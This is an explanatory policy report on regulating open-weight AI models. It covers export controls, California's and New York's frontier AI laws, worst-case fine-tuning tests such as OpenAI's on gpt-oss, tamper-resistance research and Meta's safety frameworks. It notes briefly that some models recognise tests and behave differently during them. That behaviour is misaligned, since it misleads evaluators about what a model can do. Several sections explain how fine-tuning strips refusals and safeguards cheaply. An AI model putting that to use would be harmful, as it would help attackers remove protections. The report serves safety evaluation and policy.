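The Export Administration Regulations do not apply to most published technology and software. These count as published when they are available to the public without restrictions on redistribution, and posting them on a website that anyone can visit is enough. An ordinary release under a permissive licence appears to meet this test. A licence that forbids redistribution might not, so a developer that uses one would have a weaker claim to the exclusion.

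The exclusion has exceptions. Certain computer files for making the main parts of a gun remain controlled after publication, and so does some encryption software unless it meets extra conditions. Commerce could try to write a similar exception for AI weights. That would give it some authority over Americans who post or export further copies, but copies already abroad would stay there.

The Biden administration chose not to control published model weights. Its AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 created a new control category, 4E091, for the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations. *The open weight paradox* criticises the exclusion of published weights because it left most open AI development outside the controls. The rule also exempted closed models less powerful than the best open-weight model, so one company's decision to publish would have weakened the duties on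 others, as with the security duty in the EU's Code.

The Trump administration rescinded the Diffusion Rule in May 2025, so the category no longer exists. The administration promised a replacement, but Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* found that its form and timing were unclear. The repeal made little difference for published weights, because the rule had never covered them.

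Commerce might instead act before publication, while only the developer has the weights. A directive like the one Anthropic received would in effect forbid the developer to post its model on a public website, where foreigners could download it. The developer could argue that the regulations let it publish its own technology and no longer cover the weights once they are published. It is unclear who would win, but a company that depends on the government's goodwill might comply anyway.

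A ban on publishing model weights would also raise a free speech question. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects encryption source code, partly because programmers use code to exchange ideas. That reasoning applies less clearly to model weights, which people don't read for ideas. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech, but argues that any licensing system should include First Amendment protections regardless. Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, concludes that a series of Supreme Court rulings has left the federal government only a narrow path to regulating open-weight models.

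An export order issued after publication would come too late to do what the June directive did. The law firm Paul Weiss warned at the time that action after release will not always succeed, particularly with open-source models. Khawam argues that export controls can still work at the right chokepoints. The government could, for example, pressure the companies that host a model. Axios reports that officials had considered allowing American firms to host Chinese models only if the firms guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for breaches. Such a rule would affect many paying customers, but not someone running a copy at home.

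The federal government therefore has most power over an open-weight model before release, which is exactly when its own review leaves such models out.

### What California requires

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. It is milder than SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, and mainly requires developers to explain their safety work publicly.

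The law covers "frontier developers", meaning anyone who trains, or begins to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning by the developer. A "large frontier developer" is one that, with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

California's computing threshold is ten times the EU's. Llama 3.1 405B is nearly four times over the EU's threshold but well below California's. By the 6 × P × D approximation, a model with Kimi K2.5's 32 billion active weights would have to train on about 520 trillion tokens to reach 10^26, some 33 times as many as Meta used for Llama 3.1. A developer can evidently publish a very capable open-weight model without coming under SB 53. The European Commission can designate such a model individually, but no Californian official can.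 The state's Department of Technology may only recommend new definitions to the legislature, starting in 2027.

A large frontier developer must write a safety framework, publish it on its website and follow it. The framework has to explain how the company:

- sets and measures the levels of capability that could pose a catastrophic risk
- reduces those risks and judges whether its safeguards are adequate before it deploys a model
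- uses outside evaluators
- protects unreleased weights from theft
- responds to serious safety incidents

The company must review the framework every year. If it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons.

"Catastrophic risk" means a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

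One exclusion bears on the argument about marginal risk. Developers need not count information that the public can already get in much the same form from a source other than a foundation model, the law's term for a general-purpose AI model. A company could therefore cite a textbook, but not another company's open-weight model. This keeps each release from becoming part of the baseline for the next, at least where the danger lies in information. The exclusion does not mention actions such as breaking into a network.

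Every frontier developer must also publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new or substantially modified model. The report must give the model's release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and any general restrictions on use, along with a way to contact the developer. A large frontier developer must add summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, the role of outside evaluators and the other steps it took under its framework.

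The company may remove details to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must describe what kind of information it removed, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years.

SB 53 sets no minimum amount of testing and no level of risk at which a company must hold back its model. A company writes its own rules, and the state can punish it for breaking them or for making false statements about catastrophic risk. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, a small sum for a company of Meta's size, and only from large frontier developers. A smaller company that trained a model above the threshold would have to publish the basic report, but the law sets no fine for not publishing it.

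### New York's version

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025, after agreeing with the legislature on amendments that brought it close to California's law. The bill legislators passed that summer would have forbidden developers to deploy a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The amendments removed that rule, which would have been the only one in either state under which a developer could break the law simply by publishing a dangerous model.

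New York's amended Act uses the same thresholds as California, 10^26 operations and $500 million in annual revenue. It also requires developers to publish a safety framework and a transparency report by the time they release a model. Large developers must file a disclosure statement with a new specialist regulator in the state's Department of Financial Services. Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, so a developer that publishes its weights in December 2026 does not yet have to comply. Both states also require developers to report serious incidents after release.

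### Whether the state laws treat open weights differently

Neither law exempts open-weight models or adds duties for them. SB 53 defines "deploy" as making a model available to others for use, modification, copying or combination with other software. Publishing the weights makes the model available for all of these purposes. Sharing a model mainly for development or evaluation does not count as deployment, so a company can send it to vetted testers during a staged release before the report is due.

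Rules that treat open-weight and hosted models alike can still lead to different work for developers, because a company that publishes the weights cannot cite a host's filters and monitoring when it explains why the risk is acceptable. But SB 53 does not require a worst-case fine-tuning test, or safeguards that withstand fine-tuning, which the EU's Code does require. A company could therefore write a framework that barely addresses fine-tuning.

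California's law also has much the same gap as the Code when a company hosts a model first and publishes the weights later. The transparency report is due for a "new" or "substantially modified" model, and publishing the weights does not change the model, so the company could argue that its original report is enough. A large developer would find it harder to avoid its framework, because the framework must cover reviewing risks and safeguards as part of any decision to deploy, and publishing the weights makes the model available in a new way. The company would then have to reconsider the risks but might not have to tell the public what it found.

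### Could Washington override the states?

President Trump has tried to limit state regulation of AI. *President Trump's AI Strategy and Action Plan*, a government website, lists an order of 11 December 2025 called "Ensuring a National Policy Framework for AI". The order directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and called for a proposal for a federal statute to displace many of them. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the administration needs a court to strike the law down or Congress to override it. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill.

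Congress could override the state laws and set a national rule for open weights, but it had not passed a general law on frontier models when the Center for American Progress called on it to begin legislating in August 2026. The think tank cites the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act as early attempts to address some of the problems. It argues that the president may need a temporary power to restrict dangerous models, including open-weight ones, provided that the government must disclose its use and courts can review it. For open-weight models, this power would require some form of advance notice, because the government cannot restrict a release in time if it learns of the model only after the weights are available to download.

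| Instrument | Status | Whom it covers | What the developer must do before or at publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409 and its framework | Voluntary | Developers of "covered frontier models", reportedly closed ones only | Nothing; a covered developer may offer up to 30 days' access |
| Commerce Department testing agreements, May 2026 | By agreement | Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI | Follow the agreed arrangements for testing |
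| White House accord, September 2026 | Voluntary | Six companies, including Meta | Maintain internal controls, audits and board oversight |
| Export Administration Regulations | Binding | Anyone exporting controlled technology | Obey any directive that applies to the unpublished model; most published technology is outside the rules |
| California's SB 53, basic duty | Binding since 1 January 2026 | Developers of models above 10^26 operations | Publish a transparency report |
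| California's SB 53, further duties | Binding since 1 January 2026 | The same developers, if annual revenue exceeds $500 million | Publish and follow a safety framework; add risk assessments to the report |
| New York's RAISE Act | Binding from 1 January 2027 | Mainly developers above the same two thresholds | Publish a safety framework and a transparency report; file a disclosure statement with the state |

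## How can a developer test weights that others will modify?

A developer that plans to publish a model's weights needs to test what others could turn the model into, as well as the version it will publish. The most direct method is a worst-case fine-tuning test. OpenAI ran one on gpt-oss in 2025, but few other developers have run one. Researchers have also tried to build safeguards that survive modification. Leaving dangerous material out of the training data has worked best so far, although someone with enough data and computing time can undo any safeguard in the weights.

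Neither the EU's Code of Practice nor California's law prescribes a method for testing altered versions of a model, so developers have to choose their own.

### Why testing the published version is not enough

In most safety tests, testers send a model prompts and judge its answers. One dangerous answer shows that the danger is real, but a run of safe answers is much weaker evidence of safety, because a cleverer prompt might have produced a dangerous one. According to *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, such tests can only set a lower bound on a model's worst behaviour.

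Open weights make that bound weaker. The published model is just one of the versions that people can make from its weights, so:

worst behaviour found in tests ≤ worst behaviour of the published model ≤ worst behaviour of any version made from its weights

Tests of the published version can greatly underestimate what a model can do once others modify it. On one test of long answers about creating biological threats, gpt-oss scored zero because it refused to respond, so the score did not measure what the weights could do. After OpenAI trained away the refusals and added training in biology, the model scored above human experts. Tse and colleagues add that the gap in dangerous ability between a model with its safeguards and the same model without them grows with model size.

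Testers can raise the lower bound on a model's danger by modifying the model before they test it. Tse and colleagues describe the result as a tighter upper bound, but that holds only if no outsider makes the model more dangerous than the testers did.

For these reasons, some evaluators want lower danger thresholds for open release. A danger threshold is the level of ability at which a developer must add safeguards or hold a model back. Tse and colleagues argue that the threshold can be higher for a hosted model, because filters and restricted access reduce some of the risk. An open release also gives every kind of attacker access at once, and the developer cannot choose which ones get it.

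A developer could easily count the risk from fine-tuning twice, by testing a fine-tuned model and also lowering the threshold to allow for fine-tuning. Suppose a company would restrict a hosted model that scored 60 on a hacking test. If fine-tuning usually adds 10 points, an open model that scores 50 as published would usually reach 60 after fine-tuning. The company might subtract another 5 points because it can't monitor how people use an open model, and set the threshold for the published version at 45. But if it tests a fine-tuned version, the right threshold is 55, because the score already includes the 10 points from fine-tuning.

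### OpenAI's attempt to misuse its own model

*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI tested gpt-oss-120b, the larger of its two open-weight models. The researchers assumed an attacker with strong technical skills, good training software, the ability to collect specialist data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars. This attacker could not build a comparable model from scratch but could train an existing one much further.

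The team used OpenAI's own reinforcement learning system to train a nearly finished version of the model. It first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to almost nothing, and the model kept its abilities on general benchmarks. The team then trained separate versions to be as capable as possible in biology and in hacking. OpenAI also tracks whether models can improve themselves, but the team did not test for this because it thought gpt-oss was far from dangerous in that area.

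The team compared the results with those of DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, which attackers could already download. It also compared them with those of OpenAI's o3, a closed model, to represent the help attackers might get by tricking a hosted service. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below "High", the level in its Preparedness Framework at which a model could, for example, give novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat.

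For biology, the model was trained with access to a web browser on public and internal data, including exercises in finding mistakes in laboratory protocols. It was then given four main tests.

| Biology test | Expert benchmark | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against o3 | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against the open models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practical knowledge that is hard to find in writing | 80% | One point higher | About level with Kimi K2 |
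| Finding errors in published protocols | 54% | Lower | Slightly above DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| Long answers on the stages of creating a threat | About 20% | Lower | No clear difference |
| Troubleshooting unpublished protocols | Set by 12 experts with PhDs | Lower | Clearly higher |

The model did well on written questions but much worse than experts at finding faults in protocols. In four further tests run with SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, it scored about the same as o3 on average and roughly 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek R1-0528 with browsing.

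Hacking produced weaker results. The team trained the model on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, puzzles solved by breaking into a system to find hidden text. Its score on professional-level challenges rose slightly, but within the margin of error. Without hints, neither gpt-oss nor o3 succeeded in any of five simulated networks. Other methods, such as letting the model choose among several next moves, added no more than four percentage points. Wallace and colleagues estimated that an attacker would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75 per cent of the professional set. That may be practical for someone searching published code for flaws, but probably not for someone trying to stay unnoticed on a live network.

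Most of the gain in biology came from removing refusals and improving the use of the browser. For hacking, the original model never refused the test tasks, and browsing rarely helped. gpt-oss failed mostly because it managed time badly, mishandled tools and stopped too soon. These weaknesses hurt it on long tasks of any kind, so general improvements in AI models could remove them without anyone training the models to hack.

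### How the results informed the release

OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that even the fine-tuned versions did not reach the High level for biological and chemical risk or for cyber risk, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). Wallace and colleagues write that their findings contributed to the decision to release the models. They accepted that the release might add a little biological capability to what was already available.

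OpenAI also asked outsiders to review the method. METR (2025), a group that evaluates AI models, reports that it made 17 recommendations, six of them urgent. OpenAI counted nine as adopted, but METR's table lists eight. OpenAI corrected a version of the protocol-error test that had overstated performance and added training data closer to that test.

METR notes that o3 had already beaten the expert benchmark on three of four biology evaluations, all except the one on finding errors in protocols. OpenAI was therefore comparing gpt-oss with a model that was itself close to High, and the assessment depended heavily on that one laboratory skill. METR asked for clear criteria for High. OpenAI replied that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry but did not share them, so outsiders can check the scores but not the decision.

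The review had narrow terms. METR could recommend only steps that OpenAI could complete in 14 business days, and it worked under a non-disclosure agreement that gave OpenAI approval over the published text. OpenAI did not ask METR whether publishing the weights was a good idea. The review's assumptions about attackers also left out some plausible cases. For example, a biotechnology start-up could retrain the model extensively for its own research and then publish the improved weights.

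Even so, the study is unusually informative. OpenAI had the training system, specialist data and money to make a serious attempt, and it published enough detail for others to challenge its findings.

### Measuring what a release adds

By January 2025, experts broadly agreed that the risks of openness should be judged by marginal risk, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025). The gpt-oss study shows how hard marginal risk is to quantify.

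Let W be a model's score after worst-case fine-tuning and S its score as published. The ideal measure of what a new open model adds is:

marginal capability = W(new model) − W(best existing open model)

Wallace and colleagues tested gpt-oss after fine-tuning but had scores for its rivals only as published, because they lacked the capacity to fine-tune every comparison model. Since a model's score after fine-tuning is at least as high as its score as published, their comparison tends to exaggerate what gpt-oss added. For example, if the new model scores 50 after fine-tuning and the best existing one scores 44 as published, the apparent gain is 6 points. If fine-tuning would raise the older model to 48, the real gain is only 2.

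The measured W can also be too low, because it is only the best result the testers got. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they used fairly small datasets and simple tools, and did not try putting back the dangerous documents that OpenAI had removed from the training data. An outsider who improved on any of this might get more out of the weights. Nobody knows whether this error is larger than the one in the other direction.

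The choice of baseline can matter more than either. Treating o3 as already available to attackers assumes that they can get past its safeguards and go on doing so, but OpenAI could tighten them at any time. A comparison with open models avoids this problem but makes each release easier to justify than the last. Wallace and colleagues recognise this and say developers should also consider absolute risk.

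Finally, a difference in test scores does not measure the difference in risk. Most of the biology tests used harmless tasks that resemble difficult steps in making a weapon. A three-point gain on such a test might make no difference to an attacker, or it might mean the model can help with the one step they could not complete.

### What has changed since August 2025

The conclusion that gpt-oss added little was reasonable for that model at that time, but it is very weak evidence about releases now. OpenAI had begun treating ChatGPT Agent, a closed product, as High in biology a month before it published gpt-oss. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) calculates from general benchmarks that by December 2026 the best open-weight model was 93 days behind the best closed ones. Open models have therefore had ample time to reach the level of the closed models that worried OpenAI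 in 2025, though general benchmarks cannot confirm that they have done so in biology.

The change is clear in hacking. The fine-tuned gpt-oss could not complete a simulated network attack without hints. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page summarises an October 2026 report on GLM-5.3, which Z.ai had published in stages that summer. In the report, the model turned security fixes for six Firefox releases into working attacks before users had received the fixes.

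Casper and colleagues wrote in March 2026 that, to their knowledge, gpt-oss was still the only leading open-weight model whose developer had reported adversarial fine-tuning tests before release. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports an evaluation in which GLM-5.2, an earlier Z.ai model, was a few months behind the best closed models in ability but far behind them in safety.

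### Can safeguards survive alteration?

If a developer could build safeguards that others cannot remove, the gap between the published model and its worst derivative would shrink. Researchers call this property tamper resistance and usually measure it by how many training steps a safeguard survives. A training step is one adjustment of the weights using a small batch of examples.

One approach is to build defences into the model through training. Some methods simulate attacks during training so that later attacks have less effect, and others try to make the model "unlearn" dangerous knowledge. Developers of these defences often report that the defences withstand further training on thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples. According to Casper and colleagues, when other researchers attack them, the best survive only several hundred steps of further training, and many fail within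 dozens. Tse and colleagues cite work in which training on as few as ten unrelated examples undid leading unlearning methods, apparently because the dangerous knowledge had remained in the weights. Defences that last longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency.

Part of this discrepancy comes from weak testing. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2024) re-examined published defences on models with seven to eight billion weights. Changes as small as a different random order of the training examples could make a defence fail. A defender who tries only one attack with one set of settings may therefore overestimate the defence because the attack was poor.

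In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tried to remove that source of error. They tested 21 open-weight models of up to eight billion weights against nine kinds of alteration. For each pairing of model and alteration, they had software search through 40 settings. The models included five versions of Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct that other researchers had hardened. They scored answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, according to whether the model complied and how specific and convincing the answer was. To exclude attacks that broke the model, they counted only altered versions that had lost no more than 10 per cent of their score on a general knowledge test.

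All 21 models failed, including the hardened ones, each with a worst score above 0.74. These results show that refusals are easy to remove, but not that the altered models are dangerous. A model with eight billion weights may comply with a request for weapons advice but give bad advice. A developer therefore needs to measure separately whether a model complies with harmful requests and whether it can answer them well.

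*TamperTest* (Dahlgren and Muhamed, 2026) checks a model throughout an attack instead of only before and after it. This could catch a version that has lost its safeguards before further training damages it.

### Leaving the knowledge out

Training a model to refuse leaves its knowledge in place, so an attacker only has to undo the refusals. If the developer instead filters the original training data so that the model never learns the material, the attacker has to supply it.

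The best-known test is *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025). The team removed documents related to biological threats from the training data, then trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of adversarial training on 300 million tokens of text about biological threats, and they showed no visible loss of unrelated abilities. Filtering took less than 1 per cent of the training computation, but it also removed many harmless documents. In *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, a talk about this research, Casper (2025) estimated the improvement over other methods at roughly tenfold.

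The tenfold improvement started from a low base. By the 6 × P × D formula, training a 6.9-billion-weight model on 300 million tokens takes about 1.2 × 10^19 FLOP, which one Nvidia H100 chip running at half its peak speed could do in about seven hours. This fits the estimate by Casper and colleagues, several of whom also worked on *Deep Ignorance*, that attacks of thousands of steps may cost only tens of dollars. Collecting enough good material may be harder, but researchers do not know how much of an obstacle that is.

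A filtered model can also use information that someone gives it. O'Brien and colleagues found that their models could answer questions about biological threats when the relevant text was in the prompt. Many current systems search the web and read papers, so an attacker might get around the filter by giving the model access to a good library. It is an open question whether a model without background knowledge would search as well as one that has it, but human experts search their own fields better than novices do.

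OpenAI removed hazardous material from the training data for gpt-oss and roughly halved the amount of text from several biology datasets, but this did not help much. Wallace and colleagues compared the model with o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model of similar general ability whose training data had not been reduced in the same way. Once both models had stopped refusing requests, gpt-oss was no worse at biology than expected from its general ability.

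The two findings are compatible, because removing half of the training text about a subject can leave enough for a model to learn it, while removing almost all of it may not. But the experiments differ in so many other ways, including model size, that this explanation remains a guess. Developers rarely disclose how much they filtered, which makes comparison harder.

Casper and colleagues think filtering works best when it removes a whole scientific field. It works less well for general tendencies, such as toxic language, and for narrow topics. Filtering out hacking is particularly awkward because defenders need much the same knowledge as attackers. A company would also struggle to sell a coding model that knows nothing about software flaws, though it could probably sell one that knows little virology.

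### Deciding which attackers to test for

To run a worst-case test, a developer has to decide how skilled and well funded the attacker would be. OpenAI assumed a skilled team with at least a million dollars for computing. A test that assumed a lone amateur would take less work and would probably produce a more reassuring result. If each developer makes its own assumptions about the attacker, readers cannot compare the results.

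Zhang proposes that developers describe the attacker before they run the test, much as medical researchers register their analysis plans before a trial. The description would cover six attributes:

- technical sophistication
- prior knowledge of the field
- organisational capacity
- operational infrastructure
- financial capacity
- time horizon

Each attribute has several levels, drawn from research on terrorism, biosecurity and cybersecurity. For example, a small group might have plenty of money and patience but no trained biologist. The developer could then test whether the model supplies the missing expertise. A government laboratory already has biologists, so the same help would matter less to it.

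For gpt-oss, Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI specified the attacker's technical skill and budget but said much less about two other parts of the scheme, organisation and time. They can therefore claim only something like "a team of this kind, with this much money, would not reach High by these methods".

Attacker profiles can mislead developers who assume each attacker works alone. Tse and colleagues distinguish ordinary users, skilled developers with a single machine, professional teams, and organisations with resources similar to the original developer's. A professional team can remove a model's safeguards and post the result, which an ordinary user can then download and use to cause harm without having the team's skills. Developers of open-weight models should therefore test against an attacker who combines the best technical ability in any plausible profile with the worst intentions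 in any other.

Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) argue in *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, a report for the American research institute RAND, that developers mostly use evaluations designed for closed models, which miss risks peculiar to open ones. They propose "proportional evaluation", meaning tests suited to those risks. Of the 37 families of open-weight models they reviewed, all released between the start of 2025 and April 2026, only one met all four of their criteria (PE1 to PE4), and most met none.

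### From a test result to a release decision

The framework by Concordia AI and Z.ai tries to connect test results to a decision. Tse and colleagues ask developers to consider four dimensions together:

- **Deployment environment:** where and how people will use the model, and what oversight exists there.
- **Threat source:** who or what could cause harm, including attackers, careless users and faults in the model.
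- **Enabling capability:** what a well-resourced outsider could get from the weights through fine-tuning.
- **Societal resilience:** how well society can withstand and recover from the harm, for example by repairing software quickly or screening orders for synthetic DNA.

The first three determine how much risk a release creates, and resilience determines how much of it society can absorb. The developer then puts the model in one of three zones. In the green zone, the risk is broadly acceptable even after malicious fine-tuning, and the developer can publish the weights with normal documentation and monitoring. In the yellow zone, the risk is tolerable only with extra measures, such as a staged release or access for vetted researchers. In the red zone, the developer suspends the release and reassesses the model.

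Suppose a company wants to publish a 300-billion-weight model it has trained. The framework supplies no scores, so the company sets its own limits for hacking. It rates the model yellow if an altered version can turn newly announced software flaws into working attacks, and red if an altered version can break into a well-defended network unaided.

As published, the model would solve 5 per cent of a set of hacking tasks, because it refuses most of them. The company spends $2 million on a worst-case fine-tuning test, and the fine-tuned version solves 45 per cent. It can exploit newly announced flaws but never gets into the well-defended network. The best existing open model reaches 38 per cent after the same fine-tuning.

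The company should use the 45 per cent figure for capability. The deployment environment is permissive, because anyone could connect the model to other hacking tools without supervision. Few ordinary users could fine-tune a model of this size, but a professional team could do it and share the result. Resilience is low, because many organisations take weeks to install security updates. The company puts the model in the yellow zone, even though it adds only 7 points to what attackers could already get.

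The company then keeps the weights private and gives software makers and security firms hosted access for two months. They use the model to find and repair flaws. The model's score does not change, but fewer easy targets remain. If the company repeats its assessment and finds that even a malicious derivative would do little damage, the model moves to green and the company can publish the weights. If a vetted tester instead gets the altered version to break through the defended network, the model moves to red.

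The same plan would work less well for a biological risk, because staged release reduces risk mainly when defenders can use the time. Software makers can fix a flaw in days, but vaccines and DNA screening take far longer. The developer might learn something about its model during a two-month delay without making the public noticeably safer.

Under the framework, developers should repeat the relevant tests when they change how they release a model, which would close the EU Code's gap for models that are hosted first and published later. The framework also makes developers consider the altered model from the start.

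Its main weakness is that it relies on overall judgement. Two companies could look at the same results and choose different zones, and a company that wants to publish, as Z.ai does, has a reason to prefer green. Tse and colleagues also suggest lighter testing for models well below the closed frontier. As that frontier advances, a model with the same dangerous abilities would come to qualify for lighter testing, even if society had become no better at defending itself.

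### What no test can yet show

No existing test can establish that published weights are safe. Zhang cites the machine learning professor David Krueger, who told Canada's House of Commons in February 2026 that current tests can reveal danger but cannot demonstrate safety. That month Anthropic said it could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model, might help moderately resourced state programmes develop weapons of mass destruction. Ruling this out would be harder for a model with published weights, because the developer would have to account for all the versions that others might make.

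Testing is difficult partly because weights can be altered in so many ways. People can fine-tune a model, merge it with another, compress it or edit its weights directly, and each method has many settings. Casper and colleagues say that researchers have not agreed on a set of attacks that would adequately represent the rest, and that trying them all would cost too much. Most research on tamper resistance has focused on fine-tuning, so a safeguard that withstands fine-tuning may still fail against other methods.

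Testers also struggle to interpret a model's failures. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates advanced models, notes in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that when a model stalls in a simulated network, testers cannot tell from the record whether it lacked hacking skill or the ability to carry out a long plan. An outsider might fix the planning problem with better software around the model, without changing the weights. Some models can also recognise a test and behave differently during it, so even careful testers may underestimate what a model can do.

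Developers also cannot reliably predict what a filtered model will be unable to do. Researchers do not yet know which training material produces which abilities, according to the institute's August 2025 post on managing open-weight risks, which Tse and colleagues cite. A model might work out something dangerous from many harmless documents, which a filter for dangerous documents would not remove.

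Before publishing the weights, a developer can test whether a capable team with a stated budget and stated methods can make the model dangerous. If the team succeeds, the developer has a strong reason to delay release. If it fails, the result holds only for that budget and those methods, and the weights will still be available when people have better methods.

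## How have Meta's open releases fitted with pre-release testing?

Meta has tested its large open-weight models before publishing them since at least 2024, but for a long time it reported little about what the models could do after outsiders modified them. In April 2026 it adopted a safety framework that called for fine-tuning tests before an open release and an updated report whenever a closed model became open. Six months later it published the weights of Muse Spark Open, a previously closed model, without the full evaluation report, which it said would be "available soon". EU law probably requires some of this testing, but Meta's most specific promises come from its own policy.

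### From Llama to a closed model

Meta published Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024. Its paper on the model, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, describes an uplift study, which measures how much a model helps people with a task. Pairs of participants had six hours to plan a fictional chemical or biological attack. Some had only the internet, while others also had Llama 3, and Meta found no significant difference between the two groups. A hacking study with 62 Meta volunteers also found no significant benefit from using the model.

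These studies are decent evidence about the model as Meta published it, but much weaker evidence about a version an attacker has retrained. Casper and colleagues knew of no Llama release for which Meta had reported adversarial fine-tuning tests.

In February 2025 Meta published its first Frontier AI Framework, which covered cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. Meta would stop developing a model that reached the "critical" level of risk and would not release one that reached "high". But the framework counted a model as frontier AI only if it exceeded the most advanced models already available, so an open model that only matched them could be exempt from the process.

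Two months later Meta published the weights of two Llama 4 models, Scout and Maverick. Maverick uses 17 billion weights for each token, and Meta said it was trained on about 22 trillion tokens. The 6 × P × D formula gives about 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP of training compute, less than a quarter of the EU's threshold for systemic risk. The older Llama 3.1 405B is well above that threshold.

In July 2025 Meta refused to sign the EU's Code of Practice. Joel Kaplan, its chief global affairs officer, said the Code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the AI Act. Later that month Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, wrote that the company would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". A year earlier he had argued that open models would be safer than closed ones.

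Meta's next major model, Muse Spark, was closed when it launched in April 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that Meta had completely rebuilt its AI development over the previous nine months. Meta said it could now match Llama 4 Maverick's abilities with less than a tenth of the computation. If so, a threshold based on computation will miss increasingly capable models.

Meta's *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report* rated the model's chemical and biological abilities as "likely" high risk before safeguards. Meta added several layers of protection before releasing the model to power its Meta AI assistant. The *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety and Preparedness Report* reached a similar result for a version that reasons for longer. Meta could not rule out high risk without safeguards, but judged that the same protections reduced the risk to "moderate or lower".

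That was a reasonable way to release a hosted model. It also made an open release of the same series harder to justify, because Meta was relying on safeguards to make the model acceptable, and people who download the weights can remove those safeguards.

### How Meta's 2026 framework works

Meta announced its new framework alongside Muse Spark in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026). The *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, version 2 of the 2025 document, adds loss of human control to the two earlier areas of risk. A model now counts as frontier AI if Meta used at least 10^26 operations to train it, the same figure as in California's law. It also counts if it is likely to be at least as advanced as a model that Meta has already judged capable of contributing to a catastrophe without safeguards. This second rule covers an open model that is dangerous but no longer the best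 available.

Meta starts with a plan that sets out what it expects the model to do and how it intends to release it, whether to its own staff, vetted outsiders, a small share of users, the general public through its products, or everyone as weights. It chooses comparable models to measure it against. It also develops threat scenarios, sometimes with outside experts. In one scenario, a small group with modest skills carries out the complex laboratory work behind a chemical or biological weapon.

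Meta then usually tests a version of the model without safeguards. Meta's Chief AI Officer and its Director of Alignment and Risk use the results to put the model at one of three levels.

| Level | Test in the 2026 framework | What Meta may do | 2025 instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | Further development could substantially contribute to a threat scenario, or release could uniquely enable one and Meta cannot reduce the risk in the planned form of release | Continue development only while catastrophic risks are acceptable; release only if safeguards bring the risk down to moderate or lower | Stop |
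| High | Release could substantially contribute to a threat scenario | Release only if safeguards bring the risk down to moderate or lower | Do not release |
| Moderate or lower | The model has relevant abilities but could not substantially contribute to any threat scenario | Release | Release |

Meta says a model "substantially contributes" to an outcome if it is a material factor, and "uniquely enables" it if it is the essential controlling factor. The 2025 framework mainly used the stricter "uniquely enable" test, so more models should reach the high level under the new version. The consequence is milder, however, because Meta can release a high-risk model with adequate safeguards. This is probably sensible for a hosted model, but whether it is sensible for an open one depends on whether the safeguards can survive fine-tuning.

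Meta's rules for hacking are the most precise. It starts with simple capture-the-flag challenges and gives the model ten attempts at each. If the model scores below 75 per cent in every category, Meta rates it moderate or lower without further testing. A model that succeeds on 13 per cent of its attempts at a challenge has about a 75 per cent chance of solving it at least once in ten tries:

1 − (1 − 0.13)^10 ≈ 0.75

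The test is therefore fairly sensitive. A model that reaches 75 per cent in any category is provisionally high risk, and Meta will not release it in the planned way until the company has run harder tests. The rating becomes final if, for example, the model breaks into a realistic company network from start to finish without setting off an alert, or produces a working attack on a critical flaw in widely used software.

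For chemical and biological risks, Meta compares the model with human experts where it can, but does not publish an equivalent cut-off for ability. It does give an example of an acceptable result for the safeguards. On BioTIER, a set of requests for information that could help someone make biological weapons, the model should refuse or answer safely at least 80 per cent of the time, and at least 40 per cent of the time under attack. A model could therefore pass while giving unsafe answers to up to 60 per cent of the requests under attack. Meta says it may demand more in riskier circumstances, which surely include an open release.

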